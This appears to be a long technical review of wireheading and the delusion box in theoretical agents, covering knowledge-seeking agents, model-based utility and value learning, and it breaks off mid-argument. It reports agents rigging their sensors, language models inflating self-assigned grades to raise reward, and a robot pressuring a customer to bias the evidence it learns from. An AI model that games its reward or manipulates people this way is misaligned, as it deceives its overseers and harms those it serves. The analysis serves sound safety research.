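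Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a simple version of the reward-maximiser's case. They assume that a manipulating action is available in every state and always produces the full reward of 1, while honest actions earn at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1. If rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, manipulating for ever is worth $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the most any policy could earn. Taking one honest step first is worth at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, so manipulation is better however patient the agent is. The proof is sound, but it compares the true values of the two actions, so it does not cover an agent that is still unsure whether manipulation works.

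Hibbard also says that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, but he points out that they hold for any way of assigning probabilities to histories, not just AIXI's. This includes one based on a single most probable model of the world. The delusion box therefore can't be dismissed as a side effect of AIXI's preference for short programs or its unlimited computing power.

What the argument does depend on is the way three of the agents score their observations. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, isolate this step by comparing two agents that choose a single action. One maximises expected reward and the other maximises the expected utility of the resulting state of the world:

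$$V_{\text{reward}}(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\, B(r \mid s)\, r \qquad\qquad V_{\text{utility}}(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a)\, u(s)$$

Here $B(s \mid a)$ is the agent's probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is its probability of then receiving reward $r$. Suppose a chess-playing agent gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If it wins 60% of its games by playing honestly and loses the rest, both formulas value honest play at 0.2. If it can instead rig its sensor to report a win and then lose the game, the first formula values this at 1 and the second at −1.

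Both agents have the same beliefs. Each knows that the rigged sensor will report a win even though the game will be lost, so neither is deluded in the ordinary sense. Everitt and Hutter compare the choice to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user the most pleasant illusions possible. Of the two agents, only the reward-maximiser would enter it.

Some utility functions computed from the history, such as the knowledge-seeking agent's, do not lead the agent to the delusion box. The history also contains the agent's own actions, including every program it has sent to the box, so a utility function could exclude delivery messages that the agent wrote itself. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent can't do this because its utility depends only on observations. As Everitt and colleagues point out, an agent's beliefs cannot contain more information than the history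 they summarise. A utility function based on the history could therefore do anything that Hibbard's repair does by computing utility from the agent's model of the world, though it may be much harder to write. Everitt and Hutter warn that an agent that learns its utility function from evidence may tamper with that evidence so that it points to a goal that is easier to satisfy.

### Whether an agent would find the box

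According to Hibbard, exploration can bring the agent's belief in the box arbitrarily close to certainty. This holds if the agent explores enough, but Aslanides and colleagues note that AIXI can stop exploring too early to ever find the best policy.

Unlike AIXI, the related agents BayesExp and Thompson sampling are asymptotically optimal. This means that in every environment of the class they consider, the average gap between the value of their behaviour and that of the best policy eventually shrinks to zero. BayesExp follows AIXI's policy but interrupts it with bursts of information-seeking. Thompson sampling picks a hypothesis at random, favouring more probable ones, and acts on it for a while before picking again.

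If the box always gives a reward of 1 and acting without it never gives more than 0.9, the best policy is to use the box. An agent guaranteed to approach the best policy will therefore end up using the box almost all the time. For these agents, Ring and Orseau's conclusion about reward follows without their assumption that the agent already believes in the box.

Aslanides and colleagues tested how well small approximations of these agents explored mazes. A typical maze had 10 by 10 tiles and one dispenser, which gave 100 points three-quarters of the time. The approximation of AIXI almost stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In one 20-by-20 maze, it settled at a poor dispenser and never found a better one. It would also have missed a delusion box placed where the better dispenser was. Thompson sampling did worse than AIXI in these mazes despite its guarantee, partly because it would walk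 to a tile where it guessed the dispenser might be and wait there.

These failures may be due as much to the approximation as to the theory, because the agents could plan only six steps ahead. A maze is also a poor guide to where a real machine would find its box. Ring and Orseau expect an agent to have the most control over whatever is nearest to it, which for a robot is its own sensors.

### Experiments with small agents

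The software behind those mazes also includes a demonstration of input tampering, which Aslanides describes in his thesis, *AIXIjs* (2017). One tile in the maze lets the agent modify its sensors so that every later observation carries the largest reward the program can safely represent, about $10^{16}$. The agent first searches for the dispenser as usual. When it comes within six steps of the tile, it abandons the search and goes straight there. After that, every action brings the same reward, and the agent does nothing useful.

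This confirms that the mathematics works as expected in a running program, but it is a weak test of anything else. In the standard set-up the agent knows the whole maze except for the dispenser's location, so it probably knew about the tile from the start. The reward for altering its inputs was also so large, at $10^{16}$ compared with at most 100 points per step otherwise, that it would be worth pursuing at odds of one in 100 trillion. Ring and Orseau cap rewards at 1, so an agent that already gets 0.9 per step without altering its inputs can gain only 0.1 more per step by altering them.

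Africa and Ting ran a newer test on two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news articles in one sentence. In one condition, each model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward. In a second, it still graded itself, but the reward came from an external measure of accuracy. In a third, it did not grade itself. Training lasted 500 rounds.

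The effect was greatest for summaries. When Llama's grades for its own summaries determined its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With external rewards and no self-grading, accuracy was about 0.20. But in arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades and still got about three-quarters of the answers right.

On summaries, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. The models were already overconfident, so the link between grade and reward accounts for only about 0.37 of the 0.92. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the total gap was only about 0.20.

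Training made these models more likely to give high grades because high grades brought reward. The models were not universal agents that had worked out the value of a delusion box, and they did not have to discover how to tamper, because the experimenters asked them for a grade every time. The problem was therefore easy to fix, since the experimenters could stop using the grade as the reward. Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might still inflate their grades to influence whether people deploy them.

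## Agents that seek only knowledge

The knowledge-seeking agent was the only one of the four agents compared by Ring and Orseau that did not use the delusion box. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) presents this agent as a model of intelligence in its own right. It needs no teacher or rewards, and its only goal is to explore its world completely. In Muehlhauser's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau said he suspected, but was not sure, that knowledge is the only non-trivial objective that an agent can't fake.

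An objective can be impossible to fake and still have a maximum that nobody wants.

### Ruling out environments

Orseau's first version assumes a deterministic environment, so each observation either fits a hypothesis or rules it out. The agent's utility is $-\rho(h)$, as in the delusion-box argument, so it tries to minimise the total prior weight of the hypotheses that survive. Only the utility $m$ steps ahead counts, so the agent will learn slowly at first if that means it knows more by then.

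Suppose four environments are equally likely and the agent has time for one experiment. If all four predict the same result, the experiment rules out nothing and the remaining weight is 1. If one predicts red and three predict green, the remaining weight is 1/4 after red and 3/4 after green, which averages (1/4 × 1/4) + (3/4 × 3/4) = 0.625. If two predict red and two predict green, the remaining weight is 0.5 after either result. The agent chooses the even split because it leaves the least weight on average.

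Most learning agents have to divide their time between looking for something better and using what they have found. Orseau points out that a knowledge-seeker does not face this trade-off, because exploring is its only goal. He proved that, for certain horizon functions, it eventually explores as well as an agent that knew the true environment from the start.

An agent that seeks only knowledge would not stay in a dark room, because the observations there would not rule out any hypotheses. An agent that wanted only to predict its observations might stay.

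### Noise that passes for knowledge

If environments can be random, a hypothesis $\nu$ gives each history a probability $\nu(h)$ between 0 and 1. The agent's overall probability for a history is the weighted average

$$\xi(h) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(h),$$

where $w_\nu$ is the prior weight of $\nu$. This number can fall because the evidence counts against some hypotheses, or simply because every hypothesis says that the observations are random. An agent that wants $\xi(h)$ to be low can't tell the difference, so a noisy television can trap it. Orseau told Muehlhauser that one could well call this self-delusion.

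Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired the objective by rewarding the agent for changes in its beliefs. If $w(\nu \mid h)$ is the agent's probability for hypothesis $\nu$ before some new observations and $w(\nu \mid h')$ its probability afterwards, the information gain is

$$\mathrm{IG} = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h') \log_2 \frac{w(\nu \mid h')}{w(\nu \mid h)}.$$

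This is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the beliefs stay the same. The agent can't know in advance which way its beliefs will move, but it can calculate how far it expects them to move. That expected gain equals the surprise it expects minus the part of the surprise that is pure noise:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IG}] = H(\xi) - \sum_\nu w_\nu H(\nu)$$

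Here $H$ is the entropy, or average surprise in bits, of the next observation.

For example, suppose an agent has two hypotheses, A and B, about a machine and gives each a probability of 1/2. It can toss a fair coin or test the machine. The test shows green 90% of the time if A is true and 10% of the time if B is true.

| Action | Expected surprise (bits) | Noise (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
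|---|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin, at any time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| First test | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Second test, after one green | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Third test, after two greens | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.03 |

An agent that seeks surprise has no preference between the coin and the first test. After that test, it prefers the coin because every toss gives a full bit of surprise. Ten tosses divide the probability of its history by 1,024 but leave A and B as likely as before. The 2011 agent uses the probability instead of its logarithm and makes the same choice. After one green, a toss multiplies the history's probability by 0.5, while a second test multiplies it by 0.70 on average. The repaired agent never tosses the coin while it can still learn something from a test. It expects to gain at most 1 bit in total because it started with only 1 bit of uncertainty.

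In deterministic environments the noise column would contain only zeros, so the two objectives agree, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, points out. The thesis also warns that a surprise-seeker can go wrong even without random observations if the interaction might end. If an action ends the interaction half the time, a history that continues past it becomes half as probable, and the agent counts this as one bit of knowledge even if it has learned nothing.

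The repair also removes most of what an agent can gain from Yudkowsky's encryption device. If the device draws each key at random, the agent learns the result of the draw from the key but nothing about which environment it is in. If the keys all follow from one fixed 128-bit seed, the agent can gain at most 128 bits from learning the seed, however many millions of bits the device encrypts. But this holds for an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. A real machine that couldn't work out the consequences of its hypotheses might still treat decrypted data as new information about the world.

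### What the agent eventually learns

Orseau and colleagues prove that the repaired agent, which they call KL-KSA, learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take. Their definition works for any countable set of stochastic environments and any prior over them. They focus on all environments whose probabilities a program can compute, with a prior that favours simpler ones.

This result is stronger than it may sound. An ordinary Bayesian learner comes to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn what other actions would do. The knowledge-seeker can't stay ignorant in this way, because it has a reason to try any action whose result is uncertain.

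Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give the intuition behind similar results for two reward-maximising agents that explore as a knowledge-seeker would. If the prior has finite entropy, the agent can gain only a finite amount of information. If it could forever expect to gain a tenth of a bit from some experiment, it would eventually gain more than the total available. The expected gain from exploring must therefore shrink towards zero, and once it is near zero, the agent's beliefs about the effects of all its possible actions are close to correct.

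An agent doesn't run out of information to gain if it is trying to learn a quantity that could take any value in a range, such as how often a biased coin lands heads. Cohen and colleagues calculate that the expected gain from the $n$th trial shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The total therefore grows without limit, though very slowly. Going from a thousand tosses to a million adds only about 5 bits, but an agent with nothing better to investigate would still make all 999,000 tosses.

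The ideal agent is also uncomputable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, show that a program can approach a nearly optimal version if the agent's lifetime is finite. The program keeps revising its answer and eventually gets close to the right one, but nobody can tell from the program when it has done so.

### Knowledge-seekers in a maze

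Aslanides and colleagues compared three knowledge-seeking agents in their mazes, averaging results over 50 runs: Square, which maximises $-\xi(h)$; Shannon, which maximises $-\log \xi(h)$; and KL, which maximises information gain. Shannon was awkward to run because its utility has no upper limit and the planning program required one, so the researchers had to choose a limit arbitrarily.

In the first version, the agents knew everything about the maze except the location of the reward dispenser, which gave a reward on 75% of visits. Once an agent found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn. Square and Shannon stayed beside the dispenser because it was the only source of randomness in the maze, with about 0.81 bits of surprise per visit. The reward itself had no value to them. KL wandered at random because no action had any value to it, and so it covered slightly more of the maze.

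In the second version, the agents also had to learn what each tile contained. All three explored more, and KL now led by a considerable margin. In one illustrated run, it found the dispenser by step 36, was still exploring elsewhere at step 172, and had discovered over 90% of the maze by step 440. It then kept revisiting tiles to refine its estimates of how often each one gave a reward, much like the agent with the biased coin.

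The clearest test, in *AIXIjs*, put a tile that produced random symbols next to the agents' starting point. The Square and Shannon agents stopped exploring and watched it constantly, while the KL agent ignored it. Aslanides designed the tile to trap the first two agents, and the agents' hypotheses always included the true maze. The experiments therefore confirm what the definitions imply, but do not show how well a knowledge-seeking agent would cope with a world its hypotheses did not cover.

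### Curiosity that kills

A thorough explorer may also come to harm. Cohen and colleagues prove this for reward-maximising agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. In the strong version of this guarantee, the gap between the agent and the best policy shrinks to zero. In the weak version, which BayesExp and Thompson sampling have, only the average gap does. The guarantee is modest because it compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current situation. An agent that has harmed itself irreversibly can still satisfy it by doing as well as that situation allows.

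The theorem says that such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose access to its own destruction. It rests on an assumption about the true environment called No Heaven: no policy leads to nearly maximal reward for ever. (An agent that had reached such a state could afford to stop experimenting.)

The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it has pressed a red button 50 times with poor results. Some computable environment matches its whole history so far but gives maximal reward for ever after the 51st press. If the agent never pressed the button again, it would always fall short of the best policy in that environment, and the guarantee covers that environment too. So it has to press again. If nothing good happens, there is another environment where the 52nd press brings the same reward, and so on without end. The same reasoning applies to any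 sequence of actions that a program could specify, starting from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

Suppose one of those sequences has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time. The chance of surviving is then at most about 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue. The agent can avoid destruction only if it eventually stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, reasoning that a capable agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer destroy itself. They acknowledge that an opportunity could also disappear for reasons that have little to do with incapacity. The weakly optimal agents also end up destroyed or incapacitated, but the theorem for them covers only dangers that stay within reach for a lasting share of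 the time.

As a child, one of the three wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous. An agent with the guarantee would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

AIXI has no such guarantee, and may sensibly stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that this time never comes. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed trial at step 100, the chance that the action will ever give a reward is 1 in 103. Another trial is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent chooses the first action. A knowledge-seeker would keep trying the second action, because it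 can learn nothing from the first.

The theorem does not directly cover a pure knowledge-seeker, because its utility does not depend on reward. Orseau and colleagues show that their knowledge-seeking agent avoids inescapable traps, since a trapped agent can learn nothing more. But it can only avoid traps that it knows about or suspects. Suppose a door is equally likely to lead to a trap or to an empty cupboard, so opening it yields 1 bit. Safe experiments elsewhere yield 10 bits in total. Opening the door first yields 1 + 10/2 = 6 bits on average, while opening it last yields 11. The agent therefore does the safe experiments first and then opens the door.

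### What it has no reason to spare

A knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to avoid danger to itself, because a trapped agent learns less. The formula for information gain has no comparable term for harm to others. It depends only on the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in, so an experiment that poisons a river counts the same as one that doesn't, if the two are equally informative. The KL agent in the maze left a tile worth up to 100 points per visit because it had learned enough there, and it would have done the same if those points had represented people's food.

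An agent that seeks only knowledge still needs resources to build instruments and run experiments. Suppose it could either drain a reservoir and learn 1,000 bits about the rock below, or leave it full and learn 900 bits about the fish. It would drain the reservoir even if people relied on it for drinking water.

An agent that seeks only knowledge might keep people alive to study, since they are among the most complicated things in the world. But it would do so only for as long as it expected to learn more from them alive than from taking them apart, or from using their land and energy for something else. It would have no reason to avoid painful experiments on them or to tell anyone what it found. It would also have no reason to prefer finding a cure for a disease to measuring a coin's bias to a few more decimal places.

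Ring and Orseau write that the knowledge-seeker is the only one of their four agents to behave as designed. That seems right, and its maximum would not be degenerate for a designer who wanted only knowledge, but hardly any designers want only that.

### Knowledge as a means

An agent's objective can combine knowledge with other goals. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning* (2025), which builds on Friston's theory, uses a measure with one part for reaching preferred outcomes and another for reducing uncertainty. This gives the agent reasons both to investigate and to stop, but the designer has to supply the preferred outcomes.

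An agent may also acquire knowledge even if its utility function has no term for it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends a theorem about agents that perform almost optimally across a sufficiently general range of goals. Anyone who can query such an agent can approximately reconstruct its environment from its choices. The original result covered only deterministic agents that could observe everything, and the paper removes both restrictions. A designer who wants a knowledgeable agent therefore need not make knowledge its goal, although the theorem does not cover what the agent did to gain that knowledge.

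Cohen and colleagues also use information gain, but to decide when an agent should defer to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, maximises reward most of the time. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

Mentee was tested in 10-by-10 mazes with traps that deducted 30 points per step forever. Its mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

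The test suited Mentee, since its mentor never made a fatal mistake. But Cohen and colleagues argue that human mentors could help even if they cannot recognise every danger, because many disastrous plans are too complicated or unfamiliar for a person to carry out by accident. They do not claim that Mentee is safe overall, since it may still blunder when it acts on its own beliefs. Mentee also maximises reward, so it would have the same reason as any other reward-maximiser to use a delusion box.

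## Utility defined over a model of the world, or learned from people

A knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for a delusion box, but most designers want an agent to produce something besides knowledge, such as warm rooms, delivered parcels or happy people. An agent could fake its own evidence of any of these. Researchers have proposed two main repairs. One is to compute utility from the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations, and the other is to have the agent learn its utility function from people. Both face a difficulty already raised in an early argument about smiling faces.

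### The smiling-faces dispute

In 2001, Hibbard proposed that superintelligent machines should have human happiness as their basic reward. Designers would build in the ability to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky quoted the proposal in a draft chapter on the risks of AI as an example of a design that would fail. He wrote that a machine rewarded for smiles could produce tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces instead of happy people. Hibbard objected, and *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006) records their argument by email.

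Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky's assumptions were inconsistent, because the machine in his story was intelligent enough to rule the world but could not tell a smiley face from a person. People do this without effort, so Hibbard argued that such a machine certainly could too.

Yudkowsky agreed that the machine could tell human smiles from molecular smileys. Any two different images are different strings of 1s and 0s, so a program only has to compare the strings. But the machine must also sort images into good and bad as its designers hope, and the images alone don't determine how to do that. Suppose the designers train it on three human smiles, labelled good, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled bad. Years later it encounters galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smileys. The rules "human smiles are good" and "anything smile-shaped is good" both fit all fifteen training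 examples. Yudkowsky compared this to a story about an army neural network that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks and learned to detect cloudy days. He wrote that a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake with the same examples.

Hibbard answered that people largely agree about what counts as a human being, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify things as they do. He had already changed his design in a 2004 version, so that people's agreement rewarded the machine's definition of happiness, and happiness under that definition rewarded its behaviour. He also no longer wanted to hard-wire the recognition of people, because they might one day take other physical forms and the machine should keep learning to recognise them. Yudkowsky responded that tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" could take the place of people's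 agreement.

Hibbard is probably right that such a machine would know what people mean by happiness. But this knowledge helps only if the reward depends on it. If the reward comes from a detector trained on fifteen pictures, the machine's later understanding doesn't improve the detector, and may help the machine find things that the detector wrongly accepts. Hibbard's second design lets the definition improve as the machine learns, but the design still needs some way to distinguish people's agreement from a recording of it.

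### Computing utility from a model

Hibbard's later proposal, the model-based utility function, is meant to make this distinction. Hibbard started from his concern for his dogs. He could not see them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged that they were reasonably happy. He made this judgment by evaluating his mental model of the house. Watching a film would not change that model, because he knows that films are make-believe.

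An agent can do the same in two steps. First it looks for the program $q$ that best explains its history $h$:

$$\lambda(h) = \operatorname{argmax}_{q} P(h \mid q)\, \rho(q)$$

Here $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ would produce the agent's observations, given its actions, and $\rho(q)$ is the prior, which halves with each extra bit of program length. Suppose the observations are 1, 0, 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 gives this sequence a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, while a fair coin gives it 0.125. If the first program is even one bit longer than the coin program, the agent chooses the coin program and would need more data to prefer the longer one.

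Next, the agent computes utility from the chosen program, $q_0$. The program has internal states that the agent cannot see directly, such as the true temperature of a room. Let $z$ be one possible history of those states. The utility of $h$ is then an average over everything that might really have happened:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

Suppose a room is at 14 degrees and an agent wants it at 20. The agent can try to repair the heater, with an 80% chance of success. Or it can program the box to output 20 whatever the thermometer reads, in which case the heater has only a 5% chance of restarting by itself.

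| Action (all figures invented) | Expected utility if the reading counts | Expected utility if the modelled room counts |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the heater | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fake the reading | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The history $h$ records that the agent wrote the 20 itself, so for the model-based agent the reading says nothing about the room.

Hibbard's example shows that such an agent can lose by faking even when its actions have no effect on the world. The environment has three switches, $s$, $r$ and $v$. The agent sees $s$ and $v$, and scores 1 at each step if it correctly guesses $r$. At every step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. Switch $s$ turns on if exactly one of $r$ and $v$ was on, and off otherwise, except that 1% of the time it does the opposite.

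An agent that watches $s$ always knows the next value of $r$, so it scores 1 every time. If it overwrites its observations, it has to extrapolate from the last real ones. Under Hibbard's rules, its first guess is then certain to be right, and the next two are right 99% of the time. After about 70 steps its accuracy is 72%, and it eventually approaches 50%. Hibbard proves that this agent will not overwrite its observations.

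Hibbard does not prove that all agents with model-based utility functions would do so. In this example, fresh observations are valuable because $s$ changes randomly. He notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer need observations. It would still gain nothing by faking them, but it would have no reason to protect them.

The agent also needs an accurate model. If the rare changes in $s$ happen to follow one of the agent's actions, it might infer a law that does not exist, though this becomes very unlikely with enough data. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that agents with bad models have simpler problems than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves. This is a fair reply, since a reward-maximising agent needs an accurate model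 too. But the designer of a model-based agent must also specify which part of the model matters.

### Naming the right thing in the model

The designer must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. In the example with the switches, the function refers to "the environment variable that is not observed", and the agent later finds that $r$ fits this description. With two hidden variables, the description would be ambiguous.

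Hibbard distinguishes three situations. In chess, the designer knows the whole environment and can write the utility function in terms of the board. In the physical world, the designer knows some of what the agent will find and can describe it with text, images or sounds. For instance, the utility function might be 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, with photographs and an address to help the agent find him. If nothing in the learned model matches the description, the agent fails or keeps looking. In the third situation, the designer knows nothing about the environment, so a model-based utility function is impossible.

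A designer's description of what to maximise can also match things the designer didn't want. Molecular smiles would be real, so an accurate model would include them. Computing utility from a model therefore removes a motive for tampering with inputs, but it doesn't stop the agent from manufacturing stimuli that fit the description.

A further difficulty is that AIXI considers only computable environments. *Save the princess*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that the real environment may be at least as complex as the agent. The agent could still predict its observations better than any computable predictor, but none of its hypotheses would simulate the environment's true state, so the utility function would have no correct state to evaluate.

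### When the agent changes its model

Even a correct match may not last if the agent replaces its whole ontology, the set of things and states it uses to describe the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls the resulting problem an ontological crisis. Suppose a designer who knows classical physics tells an agent to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum mechanics, its new model may not contain atoms, and it cannot plan until it knows what its goal means in that model. A utility function of observations alone avoids the crisis, since the agent's sensors still produce the same kinds of signal. De Blanc rejects this approach because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that a designer wants.

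De Blanc proposes translating the new model into the old one. Let $U$ give the utilities of the old states and let $\phi$ map each new state to an old one. The agent can then use $U(\phi(x))$ as the utility of a new state $x$. The map may be uncertain, assigning a new state partly to one old state and partly to another. To find it, he searches for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that lets each model simulate the other as accurately as possible, in both the effects of actions and the resulting observations. He measures disagreement by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which the previous section used to measure changes in belief.

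His test case is an agent in a corridor. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It wants to stand at the right end and thinks the corridor has four places, but then discovers there are five.

| Place in the new corridor | Matching place in the old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, each with a weight of about 0.5 |
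| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right end still has a utility of 1 and the other places 0, as most people would expect. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the old third place, the new fourth place would be worth 1 and the new third about 0.5. That result is less obviously right, because we can't tell from either model whether the designer cared about the distance from the left end or from the right.

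De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It requires the sensors and actions to stay the same, and the calculation becomes impractical for large models. Even for the corridor, the search found several solutions, and he reports the best of ten runs. The method also preserves structure, but structure may not be what made something valuable. A map from atoms to quantum fields could be mathematically excellent without identifying which fields make up a happy person.

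### Why people's values resist a short description

A designer could avoid some of these problems if human values had a simple definition that made sense in any model, but Yudkowsky argues in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011) that they do not. He is responding to people who propose a simple solution when they first hear of the problem. He thinks it can be solved, but not simply, and advises designers to have machines learn human values in detail and base any later refinement on those values.

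The reference article *Complexity of value* uses the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, which includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, fairness, freedom and adventure. The article's thesis is that nobody could encode this list in one page of Python code. Many of the items would also be hard to define individually, since a program would have to distinguish, for example, valuable kinds of pleasure from worthless ones.

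The article contrasts this with finding out what is true, which may have a simple core. A machine that answers many different factual questions correctly has probably learned something that also works on new ones. People discovered general relativity, for example, even though hunter-gatherers never had to solve a similar problem. If value has no such core, a machine that behaves well in three situations may behave badly in a fourth, because the fourth involves a value that the first three didn't test. A machine that had learned everything on Frankena's list except adventure might find the best possible day and give everyone that same day repeatedly.

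The article concedes that nobody can establish the thesis conclusively without first settling what makes something valuable. Someone who believes that only pleasure matters will regard most of Frankena's list as means to pleasure. They would still have to define pleasure for a machine, but that is a much smaller task than defining everything on the list.

The thesis also allows for a short *reference* to values. "Whatever the people in this town want" is a brief phrase, although a full description of what they want might fill a library. An agent could get the missing information by observing the people and asking them. Hibbard (2014) similarly argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that people cannot adequately describe their values by any set of rules, so machines should learn them statistically. He and Yudkowsky had come to agree on this point.

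### Agents that learn their utility function

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, describes how to build such an agent. His value learner starts with a set of possible utility functions and does not know which is correct. The designer does not have to know either, but does have to specify what counts as evidence. After a history $h$, the agent chooses

$$a^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{a} \sum_{h'} P_1(h' \mid ha) \sum_{u} P_2(u \mid h')\, u(h').$$

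Here $h'$ is a complete history of the agent's life, including its later actions. $P_1$ is the probability of this history if the agent now takes action $a$. $P_2$ is the probability that $u$ is the right utility function, given that history.

Suppose a robot has to serve a customer who is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The right drink is worth 1 if served immediately and 0.9 after a delay, and the wrong one is worth nothing. If the robot serves tea immediately, its expected utility is 0.5. If it asks first and the customer answers truthfully, it always brings the right drink, but with a delay, so its expected utility is 0.9.

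This works because $P_2$ depends on the later history $h'$, which contains the customer's answer. If the robot instead judged its plans by its present beliefs, it would give each utility function a weight of one half whatever the customer said. Asking would then be worth 0.45, and the robot would not ask. *Value learners and wireheading*, an online critique of Dewey's formula, also emphasises that the agent must judge actions by the utility function it will have afterwards.

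According to the same critique, value learning rules out wireheading in the traditional sense, because the agent updates its beliefs about utility by calculation, not by a physical process that it could interfere with. But the observations used in this calculation are physical. Suppose the coffee machine is slow, so coffee is worth only 0.6 to a customer who wants it. Asking honestly is now worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. The robot could instead pressure the customer into saying "tea". If $P_2$ treats this answer as proof that the customer wants tea, the plan is worth 0.9. If $P_2$ accounts for the fact that the customer would have said "tea" in any case, the answer provides no evidence and the plan is worth 0.45.

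*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies agents that manipulate how they acquire values. Armstrong finds that designers can solve the problem completely if an agent uses probability distributions over utility functions in the right way, but he adds that nobody yet knows how to build a general agent with these features.

### Choosing the evidence

Everitt and Hutter show how an agent can be misled even when its initial beliefs about utility are sensible. A person or judge with the true utility function looks at the state of the world $s$ and sends the agent a reward equal to the utility of $s$. The agent may have tampered with its sensor, so the reward it receives, $r$, can differ from the one sent.

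The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B$ covers what will happen, including which reward it will receive. $C$ covers which utility function is the true one. The agent treats a reward of $r$ in state $s$ as proof that the true function gives $s$ the value $r$. An action is then worth

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} u(s)\, C(u \mid s, r).$$

In their example, a chess-playing agent can either reach a neutral position or lose the game. It considers two utility functions.

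| Utility function | Agent's initial belief in it | Neutral position | Lost game |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| $u_2$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Under these beliefs, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent should prefer the neutral position. But it can rig its sensor to report 1 and then lose on purpose. Only $u_2$ gives a lost game the value 1, so the agent will then be certain that $u_2$ is correct and that it has done well. The formula therefore assigns this plan a value of 1.

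Everitt and Hutter prove that this agent always behaves exactly like a reward-maximiser, so learning makes no difference. After a reward of $r$, the only utility functions left are those that give the current state the value $r$, so the average utility is always $r$.

They repair the agent by restricting its choice of actions. An action is consistent if, for every state $s$ it might lead to and every possible reward $r$,

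$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s).$$

The left side is how likely the agent thinks it is to *receive* the reward $r$, and the right side is how likely it thinks the state is to *deserve* it. After a loss with an honest sensor, both sides give −1 a probability of 2/3 and 1 a probability of 1/3. With the rigged sensor, the agent is certain to receive 1 but thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that the state deserves it. The two sides differ, so the agent is not allowed to take that action.

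Consistency has a useful consequence. Since the two sides are equal, one can replace $B(r \mid s)$ with $C(r \mid s)$ when averaging the agent's future beliefs about $u$:

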